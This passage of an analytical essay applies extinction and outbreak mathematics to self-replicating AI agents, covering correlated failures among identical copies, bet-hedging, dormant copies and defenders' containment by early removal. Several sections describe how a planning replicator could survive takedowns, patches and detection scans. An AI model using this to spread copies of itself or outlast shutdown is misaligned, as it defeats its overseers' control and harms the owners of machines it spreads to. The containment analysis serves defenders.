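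Individual records appear to be worth collecting. *Density-Dependent Demographic Variation Determines Extinction Rate of Experimental Populations* notes that earlier experiments had given little support to quantitative forecasts for fluctuating environments. Its results support extinction forecasts only with detailed information on how individuals vary in survival and reproduction.

For a new replicator, such records are usually short. Tracing data from a single week can show how unevenly copies reproduce, but not how much R changes from month to month. Data from separate outbreaks can help. Kim and colleagues gave each Nipah outbreak its own R, which separated differences shared by a whole outbreak from differences between patients.

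### What later work corrected

Lande's formulas rely on the *diffusion approximation*, which treats population size as a continuous quantity that changes in many tiny steps, and uses only the mean and variance of those steps. Ovaskainen and Meerson explain that the approximation describes ordinary fluctuations around K well, but that extinction requires an unusually large fluctuation, for which the approximation is generally accurate only when R0 is close to one.

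Doering and colleagues calculated the error in the diffusion estimate of extinction time for a disease that people can catch repeatedly, under constant conditions. By their formulas, in a population of 1,000, the estimate is almost exactly right when R0 is 1.1 and about 56 times too short when R0 is 2. At a higher R0, they report an estimate about ten million times too short.

The corrected time still rises exponentially with population size, but at a different rate. For this disease, measured in average infectious periods, it is approximately

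T = [R0 ÷ (R0 − 1)²] × √(2π/N) × e^(N(ln R0 − 1 + 1/R0)),

where N is the number of hosts. With an R0 of 2, that gives about 11,000 infectious periods for 50 hosts and 120 million for 100. The formula doesn't apply to measles, which leaves lasting immunity and can die out in the trough after a large wave.

The newer results come largely from the WKB approximation, a method from physics that finds the most likely path to extinction. When R0 is only slightly above one and conditions fluctuate strongly but briefly, the method confirms that time to extinction rises as a power of K. It also shows that extinction usually happens when conditions turn bad enough to change the growth rate from r to about −r and stay bad until the population is gone. The bad period must last longer to eliminate a larger population, but its length rises only with the logarithm of K.

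The time to extinction can change greatly with how long bad conditions last. If fluctuations are brief and weak, the time still rises exponentially with the ceiling K, though more slowly than under individual luck alone. If they are strong and last much longer than the population takes to recover, the time is roughly proportional to e^(r² ÷ 2v), where v is the variance of the fluctuations in growth rate. That expression doesn't depend on K, so raising the ceiling gives almost no extra protection.

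In 2010, Ovaskainen and Meerson wrote that time to extinction in a variable environment was an open mathematical problem when the growth rate is high. They also reported that studies disagreed about whether slow fluctuations are more dangerous than fast ones, partly because the answer depends on the period over which researchers measure extinction.

### Putting all the variation into one kind

An analyst who attributes all variation to individual luck can mistake a doomed replicator for a promising one. Suppose the analyst pools offspring counts from many generations of the replicator whose R is 3 or 0.3, with Poisson variation within each generation. The counts have a mean of 1.65 and a variance of 3.47, so the formula from the tracing data gives a k of about 1.5. That looks like ordinary uneven reproduction, and with the usual calculation the analyst would estimate a chance below 1% that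 ten founders all fail. The true chance is 100%, which the analyst could discover only by sorting the counts by generation.

Attributing all the variance to the environment causes the opposite error when the data come from a small population. Suppose 20 individuals have r = 0.02 and V₁ = 1 under constant conditions. Individual luck alone gives their growth rate a variance of 0.05. An analyst who enters 0.05 as Vₑ gets a long-run growth rate of −0.005 and concludes that the population would go extinct at any size. But the variance would shrink as the population grew, and by Lande's formula a population of 1,000 would last more than 10¹⁷ years.

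## When identical copies fail together

Extra founders protect an introduction only if one can fail without the others failing too. The formula qⁿ assumes that founders fail independently, which may be wrong when conditions change. It may also be wrong in constant conditions, because a single event can remove every copy at once, or because all the founders can share good or bad prospects that nobody knows in advance.

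### One event that removes every copy

A *common shock* is a single event, such as a patch or a takedown, that removes many copies together because they share a weakness. Suppose that a shock removes every copy with probability c, and that otherwise each founder's line dies out independently with chance q. The introduction fails if the shock comes, or if it doesn't come and all n lines die out anyway:

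chance of failure = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ.

The table uses c = 0.2 and q = 0.5. In the last column, each founder instead has a separate 20% risk of removal, which leaves the risk to a single founder unchanged.

| Founders | One shock hits all | Separate shock for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.00004 |

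With a shared shock, the chance of failure never drops below 0.20, however many founders there are. Seven founders bring it within one percentage point of that floor. With more founders than that, a better estimate of q would barely change the result, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from c.

The tests for establishment have the same weakness. Seven active copies of a geometric replicator with R = 2 have less than a 1% chance of dying out if their lines are independent, but a 21% chance if they also face this shock.

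The floor holds fully only if the shock removes every copy. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being spared, perhaps because a few machines are offline during a takedown, and that survivors then have the same prospects as new founders. The line ends 98% of the time if five copies are running when the shock comes, but less than 1% of the time if 1,000 are running. A shock is therefore much more dangerous to a replicator early on. Survivors would do worse than this if a patch also protected the machines they could have spread to.

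### When nobody knows the founders' chances

Now suppose there is no shock, but q is uncertain. It is 0.1 if the new setting suits the replicator and 0.9 if it doesn't, and both are equally likely. Because all five founders are in the same setting, their chance of failure is the average of 0.1⁵ and 0.9⁵, which is 30%. Putting the average q of 0.5 into the formula would give only 3%.

This is an example of *Jensen's inequality*. When a curve bends upwards, as qⁿ does for two or more founders, the average of its values is at least as high as its value at the average. For two founders, the gap equals the variance of q, which is 0.16 here, so the chance of failure is 0.41 instead of 0.25.

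| Founders | q is 0.5 | q is 0.1 or 0.9 | q is anywhere from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 100 | practically zero | 0.00001 | 0.01 |

In the last column, every value of q is equally likely, so the chance of failure is 1/(n + 1). Reducing that chance to 1% or less takes 99 founders, compared with seven when q is known to be 0.5.

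The same mathematics applies to a language model that tries a problem many times. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) assume the model's chance of success varies between problems according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The chance that all n attempts fail then shrinks as a power of n. Halving that chance means multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor, whereas with a known chance of success it always takes the same number of extra attempts.

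Mathematically, a common shock is a special case of a shared unknown, in which q is 1 with probability c. But the two differ in what an analyst can learn from a failure. If q is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, one founder's failure raises the next one's chance of failing in the same setting from 50% to 82%, because it suggests that the setting is bad. A takedown that ends one introduction, by contrast, may never happen to the next.

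Sorting offspring counts by generation can reveal conditions that vary over time, but only comparing introductions to different settings, such as the insect releases that Duncan and colleagues analysed, can reveal an unknown condition that stays the same. Records don't include shocks that haven't happened yet, so the analyst has to estimate c by working out what could remove every copy.

### What identical AI copies have in common

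When an AI agent copies itself, as in the hacking experiment with the Alibaba models, the new copy gets the same weights, prompt and harness. Copies may also leave the same traces, such as a recognisable file or pattern of network traffic, and depend on the same software or cloud provider.

| What the copies share | How they could fail together | How they could succeed together |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | An obstacle that the model can't handle stops all of them | A method that works for one works for the others |
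| Prompt and harness | Every copy repeats the same bug or bad plan | Every copy starts with the same good plan |
| Detectable traces | A scan that can find one copy can find them all | No benefit |
| A software flaw in the machines they attack | One patch closes the route for all of them | Until then, every unpatched machine is open to them |
| A cloud provider or account | One outage or suspension stops them all | All of them have reliable hardware |

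Shared weights and prompts make the copies good or bad at the same things, so they mainly create uncertainty that all the copies share. At a given average success rate, whatever makes copies succeed together also makes them fail together. When q is 0.1 or 0.9 with equal chance, five founders all establish 30% of the time and all fail 30% of the time. With q fixed at 0.5, each outcome happens 3% of the time. Shared traces, by contrast, can only hurt the copies, and they add directly to c.

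An average success rate doesn't show how likely identical copies are to fail together. The smaller Alibaba model's 33% success rate, for example, could mean that it has a one-in-three chance against any machine, or that it always succeeds against a third of machines and always fails against the rest. If ten copies each made one attempt on the same kind of machine, they would all fail 2% of the time in the first case and 67% of the time in the second.

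### The argument over software monoculture

Security specialists have argued for decades about the danger of running the same software everywhere. In 2003 Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier, Rebecca Bace and others published *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*, a report on the dominance of Microsoft Windows. According to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, they argued that only avoiding a Windows monoculture could prevent massive, cascading failures. Geer blamed the combination of identical systems and a high density of flaws. Schneier on Security's *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) compares the problem to the Irish potato famine of 1845–49, when one disease destroyed a crop of genetically identical potatoes.

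An article in Lawfare uses the engineering term *common-mode failure*. It quotes a warning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that a design fault can make redundant copies of the same software fail under identical conditions. This is the common shock again, since more copies with the same fault don't protect against it.

Uniformity has benefits too. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, independently developed systems often work together badly, so a forced mix of operating systems could make networks less reliable and more vulnerable.

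Most of this debate is about the machines under attack. A software monoculture helps a replicator at first, because a method that works on one machine works on millions, which raises R. But if the replicator depends on that one method, a single patch can cut R everywhere.

### How alike language models' mistakes are

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested whether many copies of a model make better estimates than one. They gave 15 open models 529 questions requiring a rough numerical estimate, and each model answered each question about 350 times. Across questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. Combining 30 answers typically reduced the error by only 1.7%. If the errors had been independent and unbiased on each question, the error would have fallen by 74–79%.

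On any single question, however, the copies' remaining errors were practically uncorrelated. This random variation between copies accounted for little of the total error. Most of the error came from the question and affected every copy in the same way.

Bay and Yearick found the same pattern on maths problems. They analysed records of a small Llama model that attempted 500 problems 256 times in each of five sessions. Across problems, the correlation between attempts was about 0.40, because some problems were much harder for the model than others. Between attempts at the same problem in the same session, the correlation was about 0.0007.

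Identical copies of a language model therefore behave much like founders with a shared unknown. If we knew q for the obstacle they faced, the chance that all n copies fail would be about qⁿ. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this for 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance of failing every attempt fell exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over all the problems, it fell only as a power law, because a few were so hard that they stayed unsolved after many attempts.

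Correlation can make it much more likely that every attempt fails. In another set of records that Bay and Yearick analysed, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model succeeded in 27% of its attempts at competition mathematics, with a correlation of 0.48 between attempts at the same problem. If its chance of success varies across problems according to a beta distribution with those values, ten attempts at a randomly chosen problem all fail 41% of the time. If the attempts were independent, all ten would fail only 4% of the time.

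Researchers often summarise such correlations as an *effective number* of independent copies, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation. By this measure, Fortuna and Bertalanič's teams of 30 were equivalent to 1.10 independent copies. Using 1.10 as n in qⁿ would be a mistake because, as Bay and Yearick explain, the effective number describes how precise an average is, whereas the chance that at least one attempt succeeds depends on the whole distribution of q.

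For example, if q is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, its average is 0.5 and the correlation is 0.64. The average and correlation are the same if q is 1 with probability 0.39 and 0.18 otherwise. Ten founders have an effective number of about 1.5 in both cases, but the chance that all ten fail is 17% in the first case and 39% in the second. With 100 founders, the chance that all fail drops to about 0.001% in the first case and stays at 39% in the second.

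### Different models share mistakes too

A group of different models would have fewer errors in common, but their errors would still be correlated. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, the correlation between single answers from two different models was 0.591. Teams that combined five models of similar accuracy had errors 6.6% smaller than teams that used only one of those models, but no mixed team beat a team made up only of the most accurate model.

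*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one-third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Better models may therefore be less diverse than you would expect from their number.

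They also ran a simulation that comes close to testing qⁿ directly. Up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants, and each interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, all 20 firms would have rejected 0.3% of applicants, but about 20% got no interview. Some of them may have been a poor fit for the job, so this doesn't measure shared error alone. But an applicant who is unsuitable everywhere corresponds to an obstacle that is hard for every model, and qⁿ ignores shared difficulty as well as shared error.

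One success may be enough for a replicator, so whether any model succeeds matters more than whether most do. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports both results for 15 models. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Diversity therefore helped a lot when one success was enough, although all 15 models still failed on 1.6% of questions. If failures were independent, 15 models that were each right only half the time would all fail on 0.003%.

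How often two models make the same mistake can depend heavily on which models are paired. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often both models in a pair gave the same wrong answer to difficult science questions, counting only questions that at least one of them got wrong. In four example pairs, the share ranged from 2% to 47%.

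These experiments tested how models answer questions, and many of the models were small or are now old. The results are good evidence that identical copies share most of their weaknesses, but we can't assume that a correlation of 0.9 on estimation questions would also hold for breaking into servers.

### Whether diverse founders establish more often

Biologists have tested the same idea by varying how alike the founders are. In 2014 Anders Forsman combined the results of experiments on plants and animals. *Biological invasions, climate change and genomics* reports that his analysis accounted for population size and found strong evidence that groups with more genetic and physical variety establish more often. Forsman and Wennersten (2015) reviewed a wider range of studies in *There is strength in diversity!* and reached the same conclusion. The benefits were generally greater under stressful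 conditions, and some studies found diminishing returns from added variety.

Variety among founders can help in two ways that could also apply to AI models. Different founders may respond differently to the same conditions, so they don't all decline together, and a more varied group may be more likely to include a type that suits the new setting. But genetic variety can also help animals and plants avoid inbreeding, which has no obvious counterpart in software, so the biological results may overstate what mixing models would achieve.

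Genetic variety doesn't always help. In *Extinction hazards in experimental Daphnia magna populations*, Robinson, Wares and Drake (2012) started 160 populations of water fleas with 18 animals each, drawn from one, two, three or six genetic lines. Within 170 days, 153 had died out, and the number of lines had no detectable effect on the risk. Robinson and colleagues suggest that the lines may have been too similar, and tests found no significant differences between them in lifespan or condition. Mixing lines can't spread a risk if they are all equally exposed to it. *Benefits of increased colonist quantity and genetic diversity for colonization* found that, in a related species, mixing lines tended to help fast-growing ones less.

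Some genetically uniform founders establish and spread successfully. The marbled crayfish reproduces without males, and *Ecological plasticity and commercial impact of invasive marbled crayfish populations in Madagascar* describes the whole population as a single genetic clone. The crayfish first appeared in the German aquarium trade in 1995, reached Madagascar around 2005, and now occupies more than 100,000 square kilometres there, in several kinds of habitat. *Evolutionary dynamics of tree invasions* notes that single genotypes have also caused many plant invasions, although uniform populations are less likely to survive pests and disease.

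These successes fit the shared-unknown model, in which identical founders all do well if their shared type happens to suit the setting. They are also a biased sample, because clones that failed to establish rarely enter the records. *The General Trends of Genetic Diversity Change in Alien Plants' Invasion* has the same problem. It combined 26 studies and found no significant difference in genetic diversity between native and introduced populations, but it compared plants that had already established, so it can't show how often uniform introductions fail.

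### How much independence copies could regain

Identical AI copies could soon make different plans, because each would land on a different machine, see different files and build up a different memory. The crayfish are clones, and they can still adjust to varied surroundings. *Rapid Epigenetic Adaptation in Animals and Its Role in Invasiveness* argues that they probably do so through chemical changes that affect how their genes work, and *Genome analysis of the monoclonal marbled crayfish reveals genetic separation* found that small genetic differences had already appeared between crayfish in different regions.

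Copies in different surroundings could fail much more independently if they face different obstacles. With the Llama 3 figures above, ten copies facing the same randomly chosen problem all fail 41% of the time. If they split evenly between two unrelated problems, the figure drops to 25%. With five problems it is 10%, and with a separate problem for each copy it is 4%, the same as for full independence. Ten copies on different company networks might come close to that, but not if they all had to get past the same security product.

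Making the copies themselves different seems to help less when the obstacle stays the same. Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the models' temperature, which makes answers more random, and this changed a team's error by about 1% at most. Giving each agent in a mixed team its own method for breaking down the question reduced the error by 4.6%, but this was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing several prompts. When agents could see and respond to each other's answers, their disagreement fell by 93% while their shared error barely changed, so copies that stay in contact may lose some of the variety they gained. All these tests used short, separate questions, and weeks of different experience might change a copy's abilities more.

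Context and memory offer little protection against a shock that targets something the copies still share. A scan that recognises the weights file would find a copy whatever it had learned since it started, and a cloud provider's outage would stop every copy running there. Local differences help only to the extent that they turn a shared risk into separate ones. In the first example, each founder had a 60% chance of failing, and a shock had a 20% chance of hitting them all. If local differences halved the chance of the shared shock, but separate risks kept each founder's chance of failing at 60%, ten founders would still all fail about 10% of the time, compared with 0.6% if there were no shared shock.

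## How replicators can reduce their own risk of chance extinction

A replicator can lower its risk of extinction by making its success less variable, even if its copies then leave fewer successors on average. Biologists call this *bet-hedging*, and the strict definition requires the lower average. Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, illustrate this with frogs that spawn in several nests, so that one nest failing doesn't kill all their young. These frogs also had more offspring on average, so the habit would benefit them even if risk didn't matter, and bet-hedging isn't needed to explain it. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* warns that researchers often apply the term to any variation without checking that it lowers average offspring.

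### Playing safe and mixing types

Jon Seger and Jane Brockmann gave the standard example in 1987. In it, wet and dry years are equally likely, and an annual plant can't tell which is coming. The table, from Starrfelt and Kokko, compares the seed output of four types of the plant, where 1 is the best possible output.

| Type | Dry year | Wet year | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
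| Dry-year specialist | 1 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.762 |
| Wet-year specialist | 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.775 |
| Generalist | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Mixture of both specialists | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 |

The wet-year specialist has the highest arithmetic mean, but long-run growth depends on the geometric mean, which is higher for both hedging types. After 50 dry and 50 wet years, the mixture would have about 14 times as many descendants as the wet-year specialist.

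The generalist is a *conservative* bet-hedger, since each plant does moderately well in any year but never very well. The mixture is a *diversified* bet-hedger, since each seed has a 44% chance of growing into the dry-year form, whatever the weather, and so some plants suit the conditions every year.

Starrfelt and Kokko show how the two forms are related. When the variation is small, the geometric mean is approximately

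m − ρσ² ÷ 2m,

where m is the average success of an individual, σ² is its variance and ρ is the correlation between the success of two individuals of the same type in the same year. Conservative hedging lowers σ², and diversified hedging lowers ρ. A strategy can do some of both.

Conservative bet-hedging can be hard to tell from ordinary caution. Haaland, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments*, discuss birds whose chicks may all die if the parents breed too early but will only be weaker competitors if the parents breed too late. Aiming for a slightly late date raises a bird's average success, so the researchers call it insurance. They count only a further delay as bet-hedging, because it lowers average success but makes disastrous years rarer.

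### Separate risks and shared risks

Hedging against risks that strike each individual separately helps mainly small groups. Suppose an animal that reproduces without a mate lays three eggs, and each nest has a two-thirds chance of surviving. If all three eggs are in one nest, the mother leaves either three offspring or none, and a lone founder's line dies out 37% of the time. If each egg has its own nest, R is still 2, but the line dies out only 5% of the time. If building the extra nests reduced R to 1.35, the line would still be as likely to survive as with a single nest.

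In a population of thousands, this advantage disappears. About two-thirds of the nests survive each year under either strategy, so even a small cost of building extra nests is enough to make them a bad bargain. The geneticist John Gillespie studied this *within-generation* variance in the 1970s. In his model, when two types compete in a population of N individuals, the winner tends to be the one with the higher value of

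average offspring − variance ÷ N.

With a variance of 1, the penalty is 0.1 offspring in a population of ten and 0.001 in a population of 1,000. Because the penalty is so small in large populations, biologists have often doubted that within-generation hedging evolves. But hedging helps most in small populations, and a new introduction starts with only a few copies.

*Between-generation* variance comes from shared conditions such as wet and dry years, which don't average out, so hedging against it can help at any population size.

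### Keeping some copies dormant

Cohen (1966), in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, worked out what share of an annual plant's seeds should germinate each year while the rest stay dormant in the soil. Rees (1994) explains the simplest case, in which reproduction fails completely in bad years. A plant whose seeds all germinate has the highest average growth but goes extinct in the first bad year, while one whose seeds never germinate dies out as the seeds decay. If each plant produces many seeds, the best share to germinate roughly equals the chance of a good year, so if four years in five are good, about 80% of the seeds should germinate.

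Dormancy can also rescue the replicator whose R is 3 or 0.3 with equal chance in each generation, which would otherwise certainly die out. Suppose a random half of all copies stay dormant in each generation, and every dormant copy survives. In a good generation, the active half triples and the dormant half stays the same, so the population grows by a factor of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. In a bad generation, the factor is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.65. One generation of each multiplies the population by 2 × 0.65 = 1.3, compared with 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 without dormancy. The population can therefore persist, even though dormancy lowers its average growth factor from 1.65 to 1.325.

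| Share dormant | Good generation | Bad generation | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.3 | 1.650 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 0.37 | 1.585 | 1.02 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 0.475 | 1.488 | 1.09 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.65 | 1.325 | 1.14 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 0.825 | 1.163 | 1.11 |

Any share above about 7% makes long-run growth positive, and the best share is about 54%. Early extinction is still possible, since the first few generations may all be bad. But extra founders now reduce the risk. Once there are many founders, multiplying their number by ten divides the chance of extinction by about seven.

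The benefit of dormancy depends heavily on the assumption that dormant copies survive. With half the population dormant, at least 76% of dormant copies have to survive each generation for long-run growth to be positive. If fewer than about 74% survive, no fixed share of dormant copies can make it positive. Dormant copies also have to become active again at some point.

Dormancy can also mislead an analyst who counts offspring. If half the copies are dormant and the analyst records them as having left no successors, the growth factors appear to be 1.5 and 0.15. The line then looks doomed, although it is growing by 14% per generation in the long run. A period with no active copies doesn't show that a line has ended.

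The safest strategy can depend on the time horizon. Okabe and colleagues simulated populations that were all certain to die out. An even mix of two specialists had a growth factor of 0.8 or 0.79, depending on conditions, while a single specialist had a factor of 0.6 or 1.0. At first, more of the mixed populations survived. After about 40 generations, very slightly more of the specialist populations did, because variable conditions let a few of them last longer.

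### Evidence from seeds and bacteria

Desert plants provide some of the best field evidence. Desert Laboratory's *Bet Hedging with Seed Banks* summarises 21 years of records from Tumamoc, its research site in Arizona. A smaller share of seeds germinated in species whose reproduction varied more from year to year, as the theory predicts. The species may also differ in other ways, but the comparison tests a specific prediction and is stronger evidence than the mere existence of dormant seeds.

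Many bacteria also produce a few *persisters*, cells that survive antibiotics although they are genetically identical to the cells that die. Patra and Klumpp (2013), in *Population Dynamics of Bacterial Persistence*, report that persisters grow more slowly than normal cells in good conditions but survive longer under stress. The difference isn't inherited. According to *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals*, a population descended from a single persister contains the same share of persisters as any other.

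In fast-growing *E. coli*, about one cell in a million is a dormant persister. So few persisters can protect a colony of billions but would almost never help a few founders, since a group of ten would have a one-in-100,000 chance of containing one. For a group of ten to have a 95% chance of containing at least one dormant member, each would need a 26% chance of being dormant.

It's less clear that persisters evolved as a hedge. *Pharmacodynamics, Population Dynamics, and the Evolution of Persistence in Staphylococcus aureus* argues that they may simply result from errors in cell division or metabolism. Searches had not found a mutant that produces no persisters, and changes in many different genes alter how common persisters are, as one would expect if many kinds of error produce them. The paper also notes that occasional killing favours persister-producing strains only under restrictive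 conditions, because such a strain usually can't spread while it is rare.

Persisters may not all be dormant before the drug arrives. Researchers long attributed persistence to this dormancy, but *Observation of persister cell histories reveals diverse modes of survival* reports that cells survive in several ways. So persisters are good evidence that variation among genetically identical cells can save a population, but weaker evidence about how such variation evolves.

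Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues (2009), in *Experimental evolution of bet hedging*, saw a hedging strategy evolve in the laboratory. They kept populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in an environment that continually favoured new forms. At first, new forms arose by mutation, but in two populations a type evolved that switched between forms at random without needing new mutations. Leiden University's *Bacteria evolve gambling behaviour* (2009) reports that the bacteria varied how many cells in a colony had an outer capsule, and that a change to one of the 6.7 million letters in their DNA caused the switching. innovations-report's *Bacteria Expect the Unexpected* adds that this change was the last of nine mutations separating the new type from its ancestor.

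The experiment shows that natural selection can produce random switching when conditions reward it, but not how often such conditions occur in nature. *Evolution of Bacterial Persistence to Antibiotics during a 50,000-Generation Experiment* suggests that random dormancy may bring no benefit when food and starvation alternate on a predictable daily schedule.

New arrivals rarely face such predictable conditions. *Bet-hedging strategies in expanding populations* (Villa Martín, Muñoz and Pigolotti, 2019) finds in a mathematical model that hedging is more favourable for populations colonising new, fluctuating environments than for well-mixed populations.

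### Releasing offspring in a burst or steadily

The timing of reproduction can change the risk of extinction even if R stays the same. Some viruses leave an infected cell steadily over its lifetime, while others build up inside it and emerge in a burst that kills it. *Stochastic Theory of Early Viral Infection* (Pearson, Krapivsky and Perelson, 2011) compared the two using values chosen to resemble HIV. In both versions, an infected cell releases an average of ten infectious particles, and each has about a one-in-three chance of infecting another cell before the body clears it, so R is about 3.3.

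| | Steady release | Burst |
|---|---|---|
| An infected cell leads to no others | 23% | 1.7% |
| The line of one infected cell dies out | 30% | 2% |
| The line of one virus particle dies out | 77% | 67% |
| Average time for a successful line to reach 32 infected cells | 1.75 days | 2.46 days |

With steady release, some cells die after releasing few particles or none, and the number of new infections per cell follows the geometric distribution. In the burst model, every cell releases exactly ten particles, so at least one of them is very likely to infect another cell. The difference in extinction risk is smaller for a line that starts from a single particle, because in both models the body clears two-thirds of particles before they infect anything.

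The safer method is also slower, because nothing spreads until the first cell bursts.

Much of the burst's advantage depends on infected cells surviving long enough to release their particles, which Pearson and colleagues assume they always do. If a quarter of the cells died first, the chance that one infected cell's line goes extinct would rise from 2% to about 30%. Real cells also vary more than the model assumes. *The reproduction number and its probability distribution for stochastic viral dynamics* cites measurements showing that the number of particles released varies greatly between cells infected with HIV or influenza. The effect on speed is also less certain. *Simple Mathematical Models Do Not Accurately Predict Early SIV Dynamics* simulated SIV, a monkey virus related to HIV, and found no effect of the release method on the time to detection.

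The model also keeps conditions constant. If they changed from day to day, a burst would expose all of a cell's offspring to the same day's conditions, while steady release would spread them over several days.

### Planning instead of evolving

None of these studies measured hedging by AI replicators, so the claims about planning here are theory. The bacteria in the 2009 experiment needed nine mutations before they hedged, but a replicator that can plan might hedge from the first generation, when its line is most likely to die out. It would do so only if it planned for the survival of the whole line. A replicator trying to finish a task quickly might have no reason to hold copies back.

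Hedging would also slow the growth of a replicator that plans ahead. After ten good generations in a row, the replicator with R equal to 3 would have an expected 59,049 copies per founder without dormancy and 1,024 with half its copies dormant. If machines to spread to were available only briefly, the slower-growing line might miss most of them.

A planner may do better than a fixed hedge by forecasting conditions. Some plants do something similar. Gremer, Kimball and Venable describe in *Within‐and among‐year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals* how germination can follow cues about the coming season, spread the risk across seasons, or do both. Cohen shows in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment when a correlation may exist* that the best share of seeds to germinate depends on the signal about future conditions.

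Suppose a signal correctly predicts whether R will be 3 or 0.3 in 80% of generations. The best plan is then for every copy to be active after a favourable signal and dormant after an unfavourable one. If dormant copies always survive, the line grows by 38% per generation in the long run, compared with 14% when half the copies are dormant regardless of the signal.

If the signal is worthless, the same plan shrinks the line by 2.6% per generation in the long run, and the line is certain to die out. Keeping half the copies dormant would have let it grow. Identical copies would probably all share the mistaken forecast.

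## Estimating whether early isolation and tracing will contain an outbreak

Defenders can make a line more likely to die out by removing copies before they reproduce. Suppose they remove a fraction c of all copies in time, regardless of how many successors each would have left. The rest reproduce as before, so the average falls from R to R × (1 − c). In the basic model, extinction is certain once that average is one or less, which requires

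c ≥ 1 − 1/R.

Defenders therefore have to remove half of all copies if R is 2, 60% if it is 2.5 and 90% if it is 10. The total includes copies nobody has found, so removing every known copy may not be enough.

Lowering R well below the threshold of 1 is better than just reaching it. By Miller's formula for outbreak size, ten copies lead to an average total of 100, including the original ten, if control lowers R to 0.9, but only 20 if it lowers R to 0.5.

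### When control leaves R above one

An outbreak can still die out by chance if control fails to bring R below 1. Suppose the number of offspring follows the geometric distribution and control lowers R to 1.2. Each line then has a 1/1.2, or 0.83, chance of dying out. The chance of containment is 0.83 if there is one copy when control begins, 0.16 if there are ten, and about 0.0001 if there are fifty.

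When defenders discover the outbreak therefore matters as much as how strongly they control it. In the next table, R is 2 until defenders discover the outbreak and start to control it. The table leaves out lines that have died out by then.

| Generation at discovery | Average number of copies | Contained if R falls to 1.2 | Contained if R falls to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 63% | 77% |
| 2 | 7 | 42% | 59% |
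| 3 | 15 | 25% | 40% |
| 4 | 31 | 14% | 24% |
| 5 | 63 | 7% | 14% |

Discovering the outbreak in the second generation instead of the third helps about as much as lowering R to 1.1 instead of 1.2. The percentages account for the wide variation in the number of copies between outbreaks. If every outbreak had exactly 15 copies in the third generation, the chance of containment at an R of 1.2 would be 6% instead of 25%.

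Better surveillance leads to earlier discovery. If defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each copy in a growing outbreak, the first one they notice is the twentieth on average, compared with the fifth if the chance is 20%.

### Removing some copies or slowing them all

Defenders can remove some copies completely, as isolation does, or reduce the spread of every copy, as mask-wearing does for a virus. The chance of containment can differ even when both approaches lower R by the same amount. If the number of offspring per copy follows a geometric distribution, reducing every copy's spread by a fraction c gives an extinction chance of 1/(R(1 − c)), while removing a fraction c of copies gives 1/R + c. The table compares the two approaches for R = 2 and c = 0.4, where both lower R to 1.2.

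| Copies at discovery | Every copy's spread cut by 40% | 40% of copies removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 90% |
| 5 | 40% | 59% |
| 10 | 16% | 35% |
| 20 | 3% | 12% |
| 50 | 0.01% | 0.5% |

Removal works better because it makes reproduction more uneven, with some copies leaving no successors and the rest reproducing as much as before. The advantage disappears once c reaches one half, because extinction is then certain with either approach.

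Software from the outbreak-modelling project Epiverse-TRACE has a separate setting for each kind of control. In its example, ten initial cases with an R of 1.5 and a dispersion k of 0.1 have a 50% chance of causing an epidemic. Cutting everyone's spread by 20% lowers this to 28%, and removing 20% of cases lowers it to 23%.

*Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, the 2005 study that brought the idea of superspreading into wide use, also found that measures aimed at individuals work better than measures applied to everyone, and better still if health workers can predict who will spread the disease most. But the best target may change as control takes hold. According to *Sub-spreading events limit the reliable elimination of heterogeneous epidemics*, limiting superspreading events reduces variation in spread most while average transmission is high, but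 acting on events with little transmission reduces it more once the average is low.

These comparisons assume that both approaches lower R by the same amount, but that may take much more effort with one than with the other. The review *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) points out that isolation and tracing can fail once there are too many cases to handle. Mask-wearing and limits on gatherings depend less on the size of the outbreak, but they are often a greater burden on society because they apply to so many people.

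### How contact tracing works

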